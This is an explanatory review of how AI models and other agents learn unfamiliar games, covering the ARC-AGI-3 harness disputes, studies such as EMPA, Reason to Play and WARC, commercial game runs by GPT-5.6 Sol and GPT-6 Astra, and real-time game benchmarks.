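ARC Prize's Kaggle competition is a harder test for harness designers, because entries have to use small open models and play hidden games. The Duck, by Tufa Labs, won the first round of interim prizes, which went to the leading entries as of 30 June. It uses Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-weight model, which writes and runs Python as it plays. To save space, the harness repeatedly deletes the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent history. The team found that the model played worse with hand-built tools than when it improvised, and credits most of its gains to better models and to showing the model pictures as well as text.

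The runners-up, Reki and forge, both use Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights. Each shows the model recent boards as images, prompts it for its next action, and keeps a running memory of its conclusions. Reki refreshes this memory about every ten steps. Reki also includes rules from its designer that favour clicking small, rare, button-like shapes and stop clicks on objects that never respond. Forge can generate several possible actions and choose among them, but this feature was switched off in its best run.

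Work on forge also found that results on the public games were an unreliable guide to the competition ranking. This is a reason to be cautious about the near-perfect public scores of Pan and colleagues' system and its rivals. ARC Prize closed the competition to new entries on 2 November and scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026.

### Whether retained memory is outside help

The adapter is arguably fair because human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. A tester who realised on move 12 that blocks slide still knew it on move 13 without writing anything down. A model that loses its reasoning after every action has a handicap that no tester had, and OpenAI does not train its models to work that way or run them that way in its own products. The adapter also contains no information about the games, so the model still has to discover every rule through play.

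François Chollet accepts much of this. In his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder quotes, he allows general-purpose settings that every outside programmer can use, as long as nobody developed them for this benchmark. He rules out harnesses that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He admits that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

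The argument for the Standard harness is that a capable player should not need special arrangements. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model take notes. A person who kept losing track of a long task would write down what mattered, and knowing what to write is part of doing the task well. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The common interface also lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies. With the adapter, the reasoning is hidden, so outsiders cannot check what a model carried over. TNW also objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. However, any programmer can use the features involved.

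The adapter is better for comparing models with people. The comparison should test whether a player can work out unfamiliar rules, and human testers had their ordinary memory to help them do this. The Standard harness also tests note-taking under severe memory loss, a skill no human tester needed. The 62.7% score is still useful for comparing models with one another.

Memory does become outside help when someone else writes its contents. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash that learned from manuals written by GPT-5.6. Bedi's company, Agno, reports that the agent's score rose from 37.33% to 96.42%. A human tester with another player's manual would no longer be new to the game. Astra's adapter, by contrast, held only Astra's own observations and conclusions.

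### Whether training on similar games can be excluded

Scores from either harness don't show what a model practised before the test. Developers have had access to 25 public games since March 2026, and they could have generated many more like them, as ARC Prize believes happened with the earlier puzzles. If Astra trained on thousands of games with sliding blocks, patrols and adjustable bars, it would need fewer moves to recognise a mechanic than a person who had to work it out. Its low move counts are therefore strong evidence that it learned efficiently within each game, but weaker evidence that the games were new to it.

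Training on the public games alone is an unlikely explanation, because it should produce much higher scores on those games than on the hidden, semi-private ones, and the gap should grow as developers have more time to train on them. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, Opus 5 scored 40.7% and 30.2%, and Astra scored 68.3% and 62.7%. Astra's gap is the smallest of the three relative to its score. The gaps are hard to interpret precisely because the two sets may differ in difficulty, and developers could still have trained on generated games that resemble both sets.

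The best evidence of such training concerns Opus 5. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3's format became public and hasn't explained the model's sudden improvement. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5, although on ARC-AGI-3 it had scored 30% and Anthropic's Fable models about 20%. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

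In one game from Ning's test, which had common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It had no evidence yet of how the game responded to actions, so it must have recognised the type of game. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit training on data from the same genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

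This weakens ARC Prize's July explanation that Opus 5's rise came from a general gain in reasoning. It is weaker evidence about Astra, which Ning didn't test in that comparison and which scored much higher. To settle the question for Astra, researchers would need games built on different principles and human results on the same games.

### What ARC Prize concludes from the result

At launch, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize still holds that view. It calls Astra's result a step change and says the model meets the benchmark's standard of building a causal world model efficiently and reaching goals without instructions.

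But ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and it had warned from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was. The reason it gives is that the games have a narrow scope and a fixed format. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. The real world is more complex and often has no set goal. ARC Prize is therefore considering how its next benchmark could test whether AI systems can innovate in open-ended ways and improve themselves.

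## How fast people and machines learn a new game

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves a system needed, but it doesn't show how the system learned the rules. Other researchers have studied the learning itself by recording people and programs as they learn the same unfamiliar games. The programs store what they learn in different places. One keeps an explicit list of rules, language models keep a record in their context, and a small network changes its weights. Where a program stores what it learns affects how quickly it learns and what it retains after the game.

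### An agent that tests theories

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a game-playing program called the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA), which they describe in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They wanted it to imitate how people learn. They believed people approach a new game with intuitive theories about objects, physics and goals, so EMPA uses explicit rules instead of training a neural network.

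The games are written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A VGDL description of a grid game specifies the kinds of object and how each moves, what happens when two kinds touch (such as one pushing or destroying the other), and the conditions for winning and losing. EMPA's hypotheses are descriptions in the same language. For a game with ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ hypotheses.

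EMPA starts by treating these hypotheses as equally plausible, then uses Bayes' rule to compare them. Whenever objects collide, a hypothesis keeps most of its probability if it explains what happened and predicted nothing else. Otherwise EMPA multiplies its probability by a small number, $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the player walks into a box, which moves. EMPA multiplies the probability of "the player pushes boxes" by 0.99 and that of "boxes block the player" by 0.01, so one collision makes the first 99 times as probable as the second.

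Because EMPA can learn so much from one collision, it explores by bringing together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch. It may plan a long route to do this. When the player picks something up, EMPA marks contacts with the player for testing again, since a door may respond differently to someone holding a key. If a collision then contradicts a rule, EMPA looks for the smallest condition that would explain the exception, such as "the door opens if the player has at least one key". EMPA can therefore correct its own simulator, unlike the search program in the key-and-door game.

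To choose its moves, EMPA runs the most probable description as a simulator and searches through simulated states. It scores states higher for partial progress, such as collecting one of five diamonds, and for getting closer to the next one. A long-term search starts with a limit of 1,000 states, and EMPA doubles the limit each time it fails to find a plan. If the player ends up somewhere unexpected, EMPA plans again.

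### EMPA against people and deep reinforcement learning

Tsividis and colleagues recruited 300 people to play 90 games (27 originals and their variants). Each person played six games, and each game had twenty players. The researchers told players which keys they could press and that they should try to work out the rules. Every object was a plain coloured square, and the researchers shuffled the colours between players, so players couldn't identify an in-game object, such as a key, by its appearance.

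The researchers measured learning efficiency with this formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

Someone who completes all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores $1 \times 5/500 = 0.01$, while someone who takes 5,000 steps scores 0.001.

EMPA's efficiency was between one-tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on roughly two-thirds of the games. The main comparison program, DDQN, is a neural network that learns by trial and reward how valuable each action is. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN took 250,000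 steps to complete the first two levels and didn't finish the others within a million steps.

"Within a factor of ten" is a loose standard for matching people. Under the ARC-AGI-3 formula, a system that used ten times the baseline number of moves would score only 1% on that level. The comparison with DDQN is also less informative than it looks, because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, and DDQN was still moving mostly at random at that stage. Tsividis and colleagues make this point and don't present DDQN as a rival theory of human learning.

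Their tests with parts of EMPA removed are more informative. When they replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, EMPA failed badly on games that required a long sequence of actions before any reward. It still had the right language for describing rules and could plan, but it had no way to choose actions that would reveal which rules were true.

In Chollet's terms, EMPA's designers gave it very strong priors. They supplied a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and specified which object EMPA controlled and which objects were walls. Most importantly, its hypotheses used the language in which the games were written. Interaction rules in that language take effect only when objects touch, so EMPA couldn't express the rule for a door that opens after the player steps away and waits. The study shows that a program can learn roughly as fast as people if it starts with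 a suitable set of possible rules. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how a program could acquire such a set by itself.

### The case for testing with new games

Two of EMPA's designers later joined Ying and colleagues in arguing that AI tests should use games new to the player. Changing the colours or layout of a familiar game isn't enough, since the player's old world model still works. Ying and colleagues want games that hide their rules or goals, or change them during play, so the player has to build a new model or revise an old one.

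They add two conditions. Average people must be able to learn the games, which gives testers a human baseline and keeps designers from inventing arbitrary puzzles. The games must also require different kinds of world model, such as models of physics or of what another player wants or believes.

A new game doesn't stay new for long, so Ying and colleagues propose a process that keeps producing games, for example by changing the rules, goals or number of players in existing ones. Language models could write candidate games, and human players would check that the games are learnable. To measure learning, testers could limit the number of attempts or count how many plays a system needs to reach the average human result. They could also examine how the system explores and ask it about the rules it has inferred.

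The proposal contains no experiments, but it raises doubts about reusing EMPA's games. Ying and colleagues think games written in simple description languages are a limited test of language models. The rules of many VGDL games are also public, so a language model might have trained on them.

### Reasoning models on games that people learned in a scanner

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) tested eight reasoning models with publicly available weights on games of this type and compared them with 32 adults who had learned the games in a brain scanner for an earlier study. Each person played six games of nine levels and spent one minute on each level. The researchers count twelve games, six for each of two groups of participants, but the groups shared five, so there were only seven different games.

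Later levels introduce new objects and rules. In *Chase*, for instance, the player catches fleeing birds. A caught bird becomes a carcass. If another bird touches it, the carcass turns into a predator that hunts the player, so the order of the catches matters.

Five of the models came from the Qwen3.5 family and had 9 billion to 397 billion weights. The other three were DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The weights stayed frozen, and the harness copied each turn's reasoning into the models' context.

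Neither the people nor the models knew what the objects were for. People saw coloured squares, while the models received text giving each object's colour and exact grid position, so they did not have to find objects in a picture. In the main experiment, the models' prompt also described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules.

One run by DeepSeek V3.2 on *Zelda* shows some learning without those hints. The model first had to find out which object it controlled, so it chose "up", saw that the dark blue object had moved up one square, and concluded that this was the player. After its first win, it inferred that the goal was probably to pick up the orange object (the key) and take it to the green one (the door). The researchers selected this example, but it clearly shows a model running an experiment and using the result.

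### Discovery times and solve rates

The researchers define discovery time as the number of steps before the first win on a level. They compared the distribution of human discovery times with each system's using the Earth Mover's Distance, the average distance one would have to shift one set of times to make it match the other. They used logarithms of the step counts so that a few very slow levels wouldn't dominate.

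With natural logarithms, a system that always took twice as many steps as people would have a distance of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and so would one that always took half as many. The distance therefore measures how closely a system matches people, not how fast it learns. The closest model, V4-Pro, had a distance of 0.28, which corresponds to a typical factor of about 1.3. DDQN's distance of 3.07 corresponds to a factor of more than 20.

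| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Levels solved | Median steps to win a level again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | – | 40 |

Like MuZero, EfficientZero learns its own simulator and searches with it. Its distance includes practice on easier levels that the researchers designed to get it started.

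The distances include only levels that a system won, so a system could look human-like while failing most of the hard levels. V4-Flash had the least human-like discovery times of the eight models but the second-highest solve rate, 59%. V4-Pro, whose times were the most human-like, wasn't among the top three solvers.

V3.2 solved the most levels of any model, 65%, compared with 75% for people. The leading models came close to people on some games, such as *Bait* and *Zelda*, but fell far behind on *Lemmings*, where the player digs tunnels to guide walking creatures to safety. The solve rates are hard to compare because the conditions differed. A model had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next, so one hard level could keep it from trying any of the later ones. In the scanner, people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won. The human solve rate probably comes from play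 under those easier conditions, since about 24% of levels in the original sessions ended without a win.

An appendix to the study gives 87% for V3.2 and 76% for people, without explaining why these figures differ from the main results. Some of the appendix's percentages would be impossible if every model were scored on all the levels, so the table probably counts only the levels each model reached. This would leave out many of the levels after a model got stuck. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the best of these models were in the same range as people, but they don't establish which was better. Stronger models have since appeared, such as Astra, which used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3.

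Written reasoning made a large difference. With reasoning switched off and only past observations and actions in the context, V3.2's solve rate fell from 65% to 18%, and no model solved more than 31% of levels. Like OpenAI's July experiment, this test changed two things at once. The models no longer reasoned before each move, and they had no earlier reasoning to consult.

### Playing a solved level again

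The models took about as long as people to win a level for the first time. To win it again, people needed a median of 32 steps, while the models needed between 45 and 88, depending on the model.

Botos and colleagues found a reason in the models' written reasoning. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours. A model that had tried the door before fetching the key would go to the door first again, even when it had written down the shorter route. Smaller models also failed to adjust when moving characters appeared in different places. Larger Qwen models repeated themselves less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did so at all. But the DeepSeek models were also slower than people on repeat wins, so repetition can't explain the whole gap.

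The games didn't test what happens when a learned rule becomes false, because later levels add rules but never contradict earlier ones. Botos and colleagues recommend future games in which a safe object becomes deadly or two effects swap. A player that kept repeating an old winning route would do badly in such games. The results support the claim that these models can learn hidden rules during play, but give little evidence of how well the models would cope with the switch from the yellow key to the blue one.

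### What the brain predictions show

Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore, another collection of interactive games, record what a model does but don't compare its internal activity with a person's. Botos and colleagues made that comparison using the brain scans. They gave seven of the models the same game states each person had seen and recorded the models' activations before any output. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the person's brain signals from those activations and tested it on levels not used in the fitting.

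In visual areas of the brain, the best models' predictions correlated with the measured signals at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement-learning program stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in a signal, though brain scans are noisy and studies of people listening to stories have found correlations of similar size. Trained models predicted the signals more than six times as well as the same networks with random weights, so the result depends on what the models learned in training.

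Control tests suggest that the models' success in predicting brain activity does not show that they learn games as people do. Telling a model a game's true rules barely changed its predictions, and cutting the history it received to a tenth weakened them only modestly. Both changes should have mattered much more if the predictions had depended on learning the rules.

The models also weren't playing during this test, and they produced no plans or reasoning. Botos and colleagues conclude that the test measures how similarly models and brains represent the current state of a game, not how similarly they learn or plan. The best predictor of brain activity was a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, which wasn't one of the best players. The comparison with EMPA is incomplete because it used only EMPA's account of the rules and left out its exploration and planning.

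### Counting exposures to a rule

Discovery times depend on several abilities. A player may take long to win because it misunderstands a mechanic, explores badly or can't find the goal. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (November 2026), Onoda, Kawano and colleagues isolated the first of these causes by measuring how many times a network has to see a mechanic before it can predict its effects.

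The study used 279 recordings of people playing 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, up to the end of level 2, and labelled 69 recurring mechanics in those games. Each occurrence of a mechanic counts as one exposure. The network predicts each screen before seeing it, so when a recording shows a pushed block sliding to a wall for the fourth time, the network has had three earlier exposures to that mechanic.

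Their scoring method, MechEval, checks only the cells that the mechanic changes. Most of the screen stays the same, so copying the previous screen gets 98.8% of all cells right. If the sliding block changes eight cells and the network predicts six correctly, it scores 75%. A mechanic meets the researchers' criterion once accuracy reaches 80% and stays at or above that level for all later exposures.

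The network, WARC, has 35 million weights and was trained on recordings of other games. Its input is only the last three screens and actions. After each move, it adjusts its weights in 20 small steps, using recent moves and a sample of older ones. This is test-time training applied to a stream of moves instead of a puzzle's fixed examples.

| Method | Accuracy over all exposures | Mechanics that met the criterion |
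|---|---|---|
| WARC with weight updates | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC without updates | 18.4% | 14% |
| WARC with updates but no earlier training | 35.0% | 49% |
| Look-up of earlier moves | 32.9% | 23% |

Half of the mechanics met the criterion within about 80 exposures. People probably need far fewer. In the human recordings, a typical mechanic occurred about 30 times by the end of level 2, and many of those were ordinary moves by players who already knew what the key did. The comparison is rough because nobody asked the players to predict each changed cell.

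### Whether WARC learned rules or stored moves

High accuracy could come from storing past moves and repeating their results. The look-up program tests how accurate this method is. For each cell, it finds earlier cells that had the same colours around them when the player took the same type of action, and predicts the same result. It reached 32.9% accuracy, less than half of WARC's. Using a larger surrounding area raised this only to 34.5%.

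In a second, more direct test, Onoda and colleagues let WARC learn from one person's recording, then stopped the updates and had it predict moves in other people's recordings. After ten to nineteen exposures, its accuracy on moves that hadn't appeared in the first recording was about 80% for key presses and 70% for clicks. Stored moves can't explain these results, although WARC predicted familiar key presses more accurately. When it predicted clicks in level 2 after learning only from level 1, its accuracy was just 40%.

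The researchers also removed every occurrence of a chosen mechanic from WARC's training but kept the number of updates the same. Accuracy on that mechanic stayed close to what it was without updates, so WARC needed examples of the mechanic itself to learn it.

Some of WARC's rules were too broad. After learning that a key moves an object, but before learning that walls stop it, WARC tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall in its way. In the affected area, it correctly left 58% of the cells unchanged, compared with 89% for the version without updates.

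### From prediction to play

Onoda and colleagues tested whether better predictions improve play by attaching WARC to an exploration program, which tries actions that WARC predicts will lead to unfamiliar screens. Over the first 1,000 actions in each of the 25 public games, the program's RHAE was 0.15 without a world model and 0.46 with WARC.

These scores use a scale of 0 to 100, so even after tripling to 0.46, the score was less than half of one percent. The team's Kaggle entry scored 0.20 on hidden games, presumably on the same scale. WARC also raised the share of runs that completed level 1 from 32% to 46%, which shows more progress than the RHAE figures do.

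The researchers then replaced WARC with perfect knowledge of what each action would do. The score reached only 1.39, and the program still completed no levels in five of the games. Its main weakness was therefore how it chose actions. It searched for new screens and had no representation of the game's goal.

### Learning in context and learning in weights

WARC's weights are its only long-term record of a game. Onoda and colleagues compared it with a version that carries activations from one move to the next, as the Sokoban networks do. This version's accuracy was 24.0% without weight updates and 70.0% with them, about the same as WARC's.

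That seemingly strong evidence for learning in weights comes from a small network trained on only 16 or 17 games. Onoda and colleagues point out that networks become able to learn in context by training on many environments. Botos and colleagues tested language models that had much broader training and learned new games with frozen weights. Whether a system needs weight updates therefore seems to depend on what it learned beforehand. No experiment here compares the two methods in a large language model playing the same games.

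Each method has practical drawbacks. A language model can use a discovery on its next move and write it as a general rule, but it depends on the harness to keep that text. Changing the weights avoids the context-length limit but takes time. In two timed games, WARC took 0.74 seconds per action, mostly for updates. Updating only after every fifth move lowered accuracy over the first four exposures by 10.5 percentage points. New updates can also overwrite older knowledge, so WARC keeps training on earlier moves.

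Adding a small set of adjustable weights and leaving the rest fixed worked about as well overall as changing every weight, and slightly better over the first few exposures. A developer could in principle save such a set for each game, though the study didn't test this.

### What remains after the game

None of these systems, as tested, became better at learning games by playing one after another. Playing a game did not change the language models' weights, so anything they learned was lost with the context unless someone saved it. Onoda and colleagues discarded the updated WARC after each recording and started the next recording with the original. EMPA began each game with every possible description equally plausible.

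Like the ARC-AGI-3 testers, the people compared with EMPA could apply lessons from earlier games, but EMPA couldn't. Tsividis and colleagues put each person's six games in random order, which spreads this advantage across the games without removing it. Part of the human efficiency in their study may therefore come from practice on the earlier games.

Ying and colleagues distinguish two benefits of experience. Learning what a mushroom does in the first level of *Super Mario* helps in the next level, while mastering one platform game helps a player learn a different one. The WARC study found evidence of the second benefit. Training on other games before the test almost doubled accuracy, from 35.0% to 69.1%.

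Another experiment, with a variant of WARC, suggests that the variety of training games matters more than the number of recordings. Onoda and colleagues trained the network on different numbers of games, let it adapt to five others, and measured how often it predicted the whole next screen correctly. Accuracy rose from 26.8% after training on two games to 35.3% after training on twenty. With similar amounts of data, two recordings from each of twenty games gave 34.0%, while all the recordings from four games gave 29.2%. Before adapting, no version predicted more than 3% of screens correctly, so the earlier training had mostly helped the network learn the new rules faster rather than giving it knowledge of them in advance.

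This evidence is limited because it comes from one training run per version and five test games, which the researchers had looked at while developing the method. Some of the transfer was between very similar mechanics. Without updates, WARC's median accuracy on the bars that count down a player's remaining moves was 32% when a training game had a bar of the same form, and 2% otherwise.

The transfer also came from a prepared set of human recordings, not from games that WARC had played itself. To test retention, researchers could have a system play one game, then several others, and then new levels of the first. If it needed fewer moves on those levels than an identical system that had never played the game, it would have retained something useful. To test transfer, they would need a different final game that shares some mechanics with the earlier ones, and a human group that plays the same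 sequence.

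## General models in commercial video games and board games

General models have now finished several commercial games, which are longer and more varied than the small games in these learning studies. But four things can help a model win without on-the-fly reasoning, and the key-and-door game illustrates each of them.

- **Guides in the training data.** If the game had been on sale for twenty years, thousands of web pages would explain which key opens the door. Random levels only partly solve this problem. NetHack, a dungeon game that AI researchers often use, builds a new dungeon for every attempt, but its source code and decades of players' advice are public.
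- **Privileged game data.** A program that can read the game's files can look up the right key without trying either one.
- **Task-specific harnesses.** A designer who has played the game can build in a hint, such as fetching the other key whenever the door stays shut.
- **Unlimited thinking time.** If guards patrolled the grid and the game paused before every move, a model could spend ten minutes on a decision that a person has to make in half a second.

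### Pokémon, Slay the Spire and Baba Is You

In July 2026, OpenAI listed several commercial games that GPT-5.6 Sol had played. One was *Pokémon FireRed*, in which the player explores a large map, trains a team of creatures and fights turn-based battles. Sol finished it on a public stream with a vision-only harness, so it had to work out what was happening in the game from the screen image.

That rules out privileged data, but not prior knowledge from guides. *FireRed* is a 2004 remake of one of the world's best-known games, and Sol's training data almost certainly contained full walkthroughs. The game also waits for the player most of the time. OpenAI gives no step count, so it is unclear whether Sol played efficiently or wandered for long stretches. Still, finishing such a long game shows that Sol could pursue a goal over many steps.

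OpenAI contrasted this success with Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, and blamed the low score on the official harness. Another possible explanation is that detailed guides are available online for the game Sol played well, but not for the games in ARC-AGI-3. Both explanations may be partly right, because better memory settings raised Sol's score but still left it below OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score.

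Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* mentions other ways developers have tried to play *Pokémon Red*: a small custom model, and a harness in which Claude coaches Jev, a model that returns structured decisions instead of free text. If the coached system finished the game, both models and the harness would have contributed to the result.

*Slay the Spire* is a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting turn-based battles. The cards and enemies change with every attempt, so a stored list of moves would be useless. Sol beat it using the computer-use feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which wasn't made for this game, although many strategy guides to the game exist.

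The sequel gives stronger evidence because it came out after Sol's knowledge cut-off. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed Sol in Codex beating a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. Sol can't have learned that challenge in training, or read guides to the finished game. But the sequel keeps the original's basic design, and each card states what it does, so Sol had to combine stated rules in new ways, as models do when adding in base 9, but didn't have to discover hidden ones. OpenAI reports this one win without saying how many attempts failed, how often people beat the same challenge, or whether Sol could search the web as it played.

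*Baba Is You* comes closer to the switch from the yellow key to the blue one. Its rules are sentences made of word blocks on the board, such as "wall is stop", and the player changes them by pushing the blocks. Sol completed the first stages, which are the easiest and are explained on many websites. The current rules are also always visible.

### Portal and World of Warcraft

GPT-6 Astra finished *Portal*, a 2007 puzzle game, in September 2026. The player crosses a series of test rooms by creating pairs of linked openings in the walls, floors and ceilings. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes the setup by an enthusiast called CozyBlaze. The game stayed paused while Astra processed screenshots and the player's position. Astra then sent a series of inputs, and a modified pausing tool let the game run while the inputs were carried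 out.

The run took 3,336 tool calls, about one every 26 seconds, and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices. The full recording lasts about 24 hours and a version without the pauses lasts about two, so Astra spent most of the time thinking. Solutions to all the rooms have been online for years, but Astra still had to turn any it remembered into exact movements in three-dimensional space, although knowing the player's position made this easier. CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't count as a benchmark.

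Astra's *World of Warcraft* run relied far more on privileged data. In this online role-playing game, players complete quests for computer-controlled characters and fight monsters. Astra played on a private server through agent-wow, an open-source client with no built-in movement or combat, so the AI agent has to write the code it needs. According to the developer, Astra needed only one prompt to finish every quest in the orcs' starting zone, which it did in 40 minutes without dying.

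Astra received no images of the game. It wrote software that tracked the surrounding world using 28 types of message from the server, and it took the locations of quest givers and monsters from the server's database. For navigation, it wrote a program that calculated routes from the server's map files, and it sometimes exploited places where the map failed to block movement.

The developer compares the database to the fan websites that people consult. Those sites can be wrong, as Tom's Hardware points out, while Astra read the same data that the server runs on. Astra did plan, for instance by taking two quests for the same cave so that it could complete them in one trip. But the run is better evidence of programming skill than of an ability to learn an unfamiliar game, because Astra could look up much of what it needed. By contrast, when it wrote a simulator for the ARC-AGI-3 maze tu93, it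 had to infer the patrols' movements from the screen.

Privileged data is useful for some practical purposes, such as testing games. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes Buddy, an agent that tests games mainly by reading their internal state but can also request screenshots. This approach works for unreleased games and needs no special training, although, according to the paper, screen-based agents can be better at testing fast combat.

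The table applies the four questions to each run.

| Run | Guides probably in training data | What the model received | Harness | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon FireRed*, Sol | Many | Screen | Vision-only | Game mostly waits |
| *Slay the Spire*, Sol | Many | Screen | General computer-use tool | Game waits |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, Sol | For the original game | Not stated | General coding agent | Game waits |
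| *Baba Is You*, first stages, Sol | Many | Not stated | Not stated | Game waits |
| *Portal*, Astra | Many | Screenshots and player's position | Pausing tool adapted for the run | Game paused |
| *World of Warcraft*, first zone, Astra | Many | Server messages, quest database, map files | Basic client, extended by Astra | No pause mentioned |

### AI GameStore's comparison with people

None of those runs had a human comparison group. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) included one for 100 short games. It followed an earlier argument by Ying and others for testing AI on games that people can learn. The researchers started with popular titles on Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They also dropped games that take more than a few minutes or, like poker, need specialist knowledge.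 Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each remaining game, and people then played it and requested corrections.

The 106 human players, recruited online, each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played each game three times. The harness paused the game every second and showed the model recent screenshots and its notes. The model then gave its key presses for the next second in five parts. It could therefore change its plan only once per second of play, but it had no time limit for each decision.

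The researchers scored each game as follows:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's points}}{\text{median human's points}}, \quad \text{limited to between 1 and 10,000}$$

They then took the geometric mean over the 100 games. The best model scored 8.5, compared with 100 for the human median.

Near-zero results sharply lower a geometric mean. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 27 on the other 65 would end up with 8.5, although its ordinary average would be about 18. The actual results followed a similar pattern. The models got less than 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games, and 10% to 30% on most of the rest. A person's score would also fall sharply. Someone who matched the median in nine out of ten games and scored nothing in the other would get 63.

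The models had two of the four advantages: guides and extra thinking time. Human raters judged the mechanics of the new versions very similar to those of the originals, so guides to the originals could have helped. The prompt also described each game. The models typically needed at least 20 minutes for a game that people played in two minutes. They had no access to internal game data, and the harness contained no strategies for individual games.

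Slow reactions don't explain the gap well, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based strategy games that need little precise timing. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game world works. The harness may partly explain the weakness in memory, since the models had to rely on their notes and a few recent screenshots. On ARC-AGI-3, retaining more of the conversation raised scores greatly.

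This is good evidence that the models of late 2025 were far worse than people at picking up casual games. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026, so we can't tell from this evidence how the models of late 2026 compare.

### Games that don't wait

Pausing a game while a model thinks removes the time pressure that every human player faces. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models on 20 games and 30 web tasks that continue while the model thinks. In one game, the model steers a moving snake to eat five apples, and in one web task, it has to win an auction before bidding closes. The harness labels everything on screen that the model can interact with, so the model should rarely fail to find a button.

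The 27 human participants succeeded in 72.0% of their attempts at the games, while the best model succeeded in 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. Tang and colleagues think people needed longer to understand the unfamiliar rules. The low human score may mean that the countdown mostly tested how fast people could read the instructions.

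To separate slowness from bad decisions, the researchers ran the same tasks with three clocks. One ran in real time and one stopped while the model was thinking. The other charged the model for the length of its output, with a delay of

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{64} \text{ seconds}$$

for $n$ tokens. A model that writes 320 tokens before acting therefore acts five seconds late, however fast its servers are.

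| Model, high reasoning effort | Real time | Charged per token | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 30% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 34% | 70% |

Most of the failures in real time therefore came from acting late. Faster servers would help, but the middle column suggests that both models also write too much before they act. Speed alone isn't enough, since Jev, the decision model, responds in under a second but solved only 8% of the tasks on all three attempts. The figures in the table combine games and web tasks, so the paused scores don't show that these models would match people on the games alone.

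*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay without changing the model. In most harnesses, the model sends one action each time it is called, and GPT-6.1 Sol typically takes about six seconds per call. AutoPILOT also lets the model send a list of actions or write a short program that reads the screen and plays for up to two minutes. In the space shooter *Praxis Fighter X*, Sol lost three times, then won by writing a program that found its ship and nearby bullets by their colours, dodged the bullets and kept firing.

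The researchers compared AutoPILOT with VISTA, a harness that had helped an existing model get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. They used 120 browser games, which they sorted by what happens when the player does nothing for a minute. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's success rates.

| Type of game | VISTA, paused | VISTA, real time | AutoPILOT, paused | AutoPILOT, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle players get hurt | 56.7% | 16.7% | 73.3% | 62.5% |
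| Game moves on harmlessly | 55.8% | 37.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Turn-based | 55.8% | 60.8% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| All 120 games | 56.1% | 38.3% | 73.1% | 68.6% |

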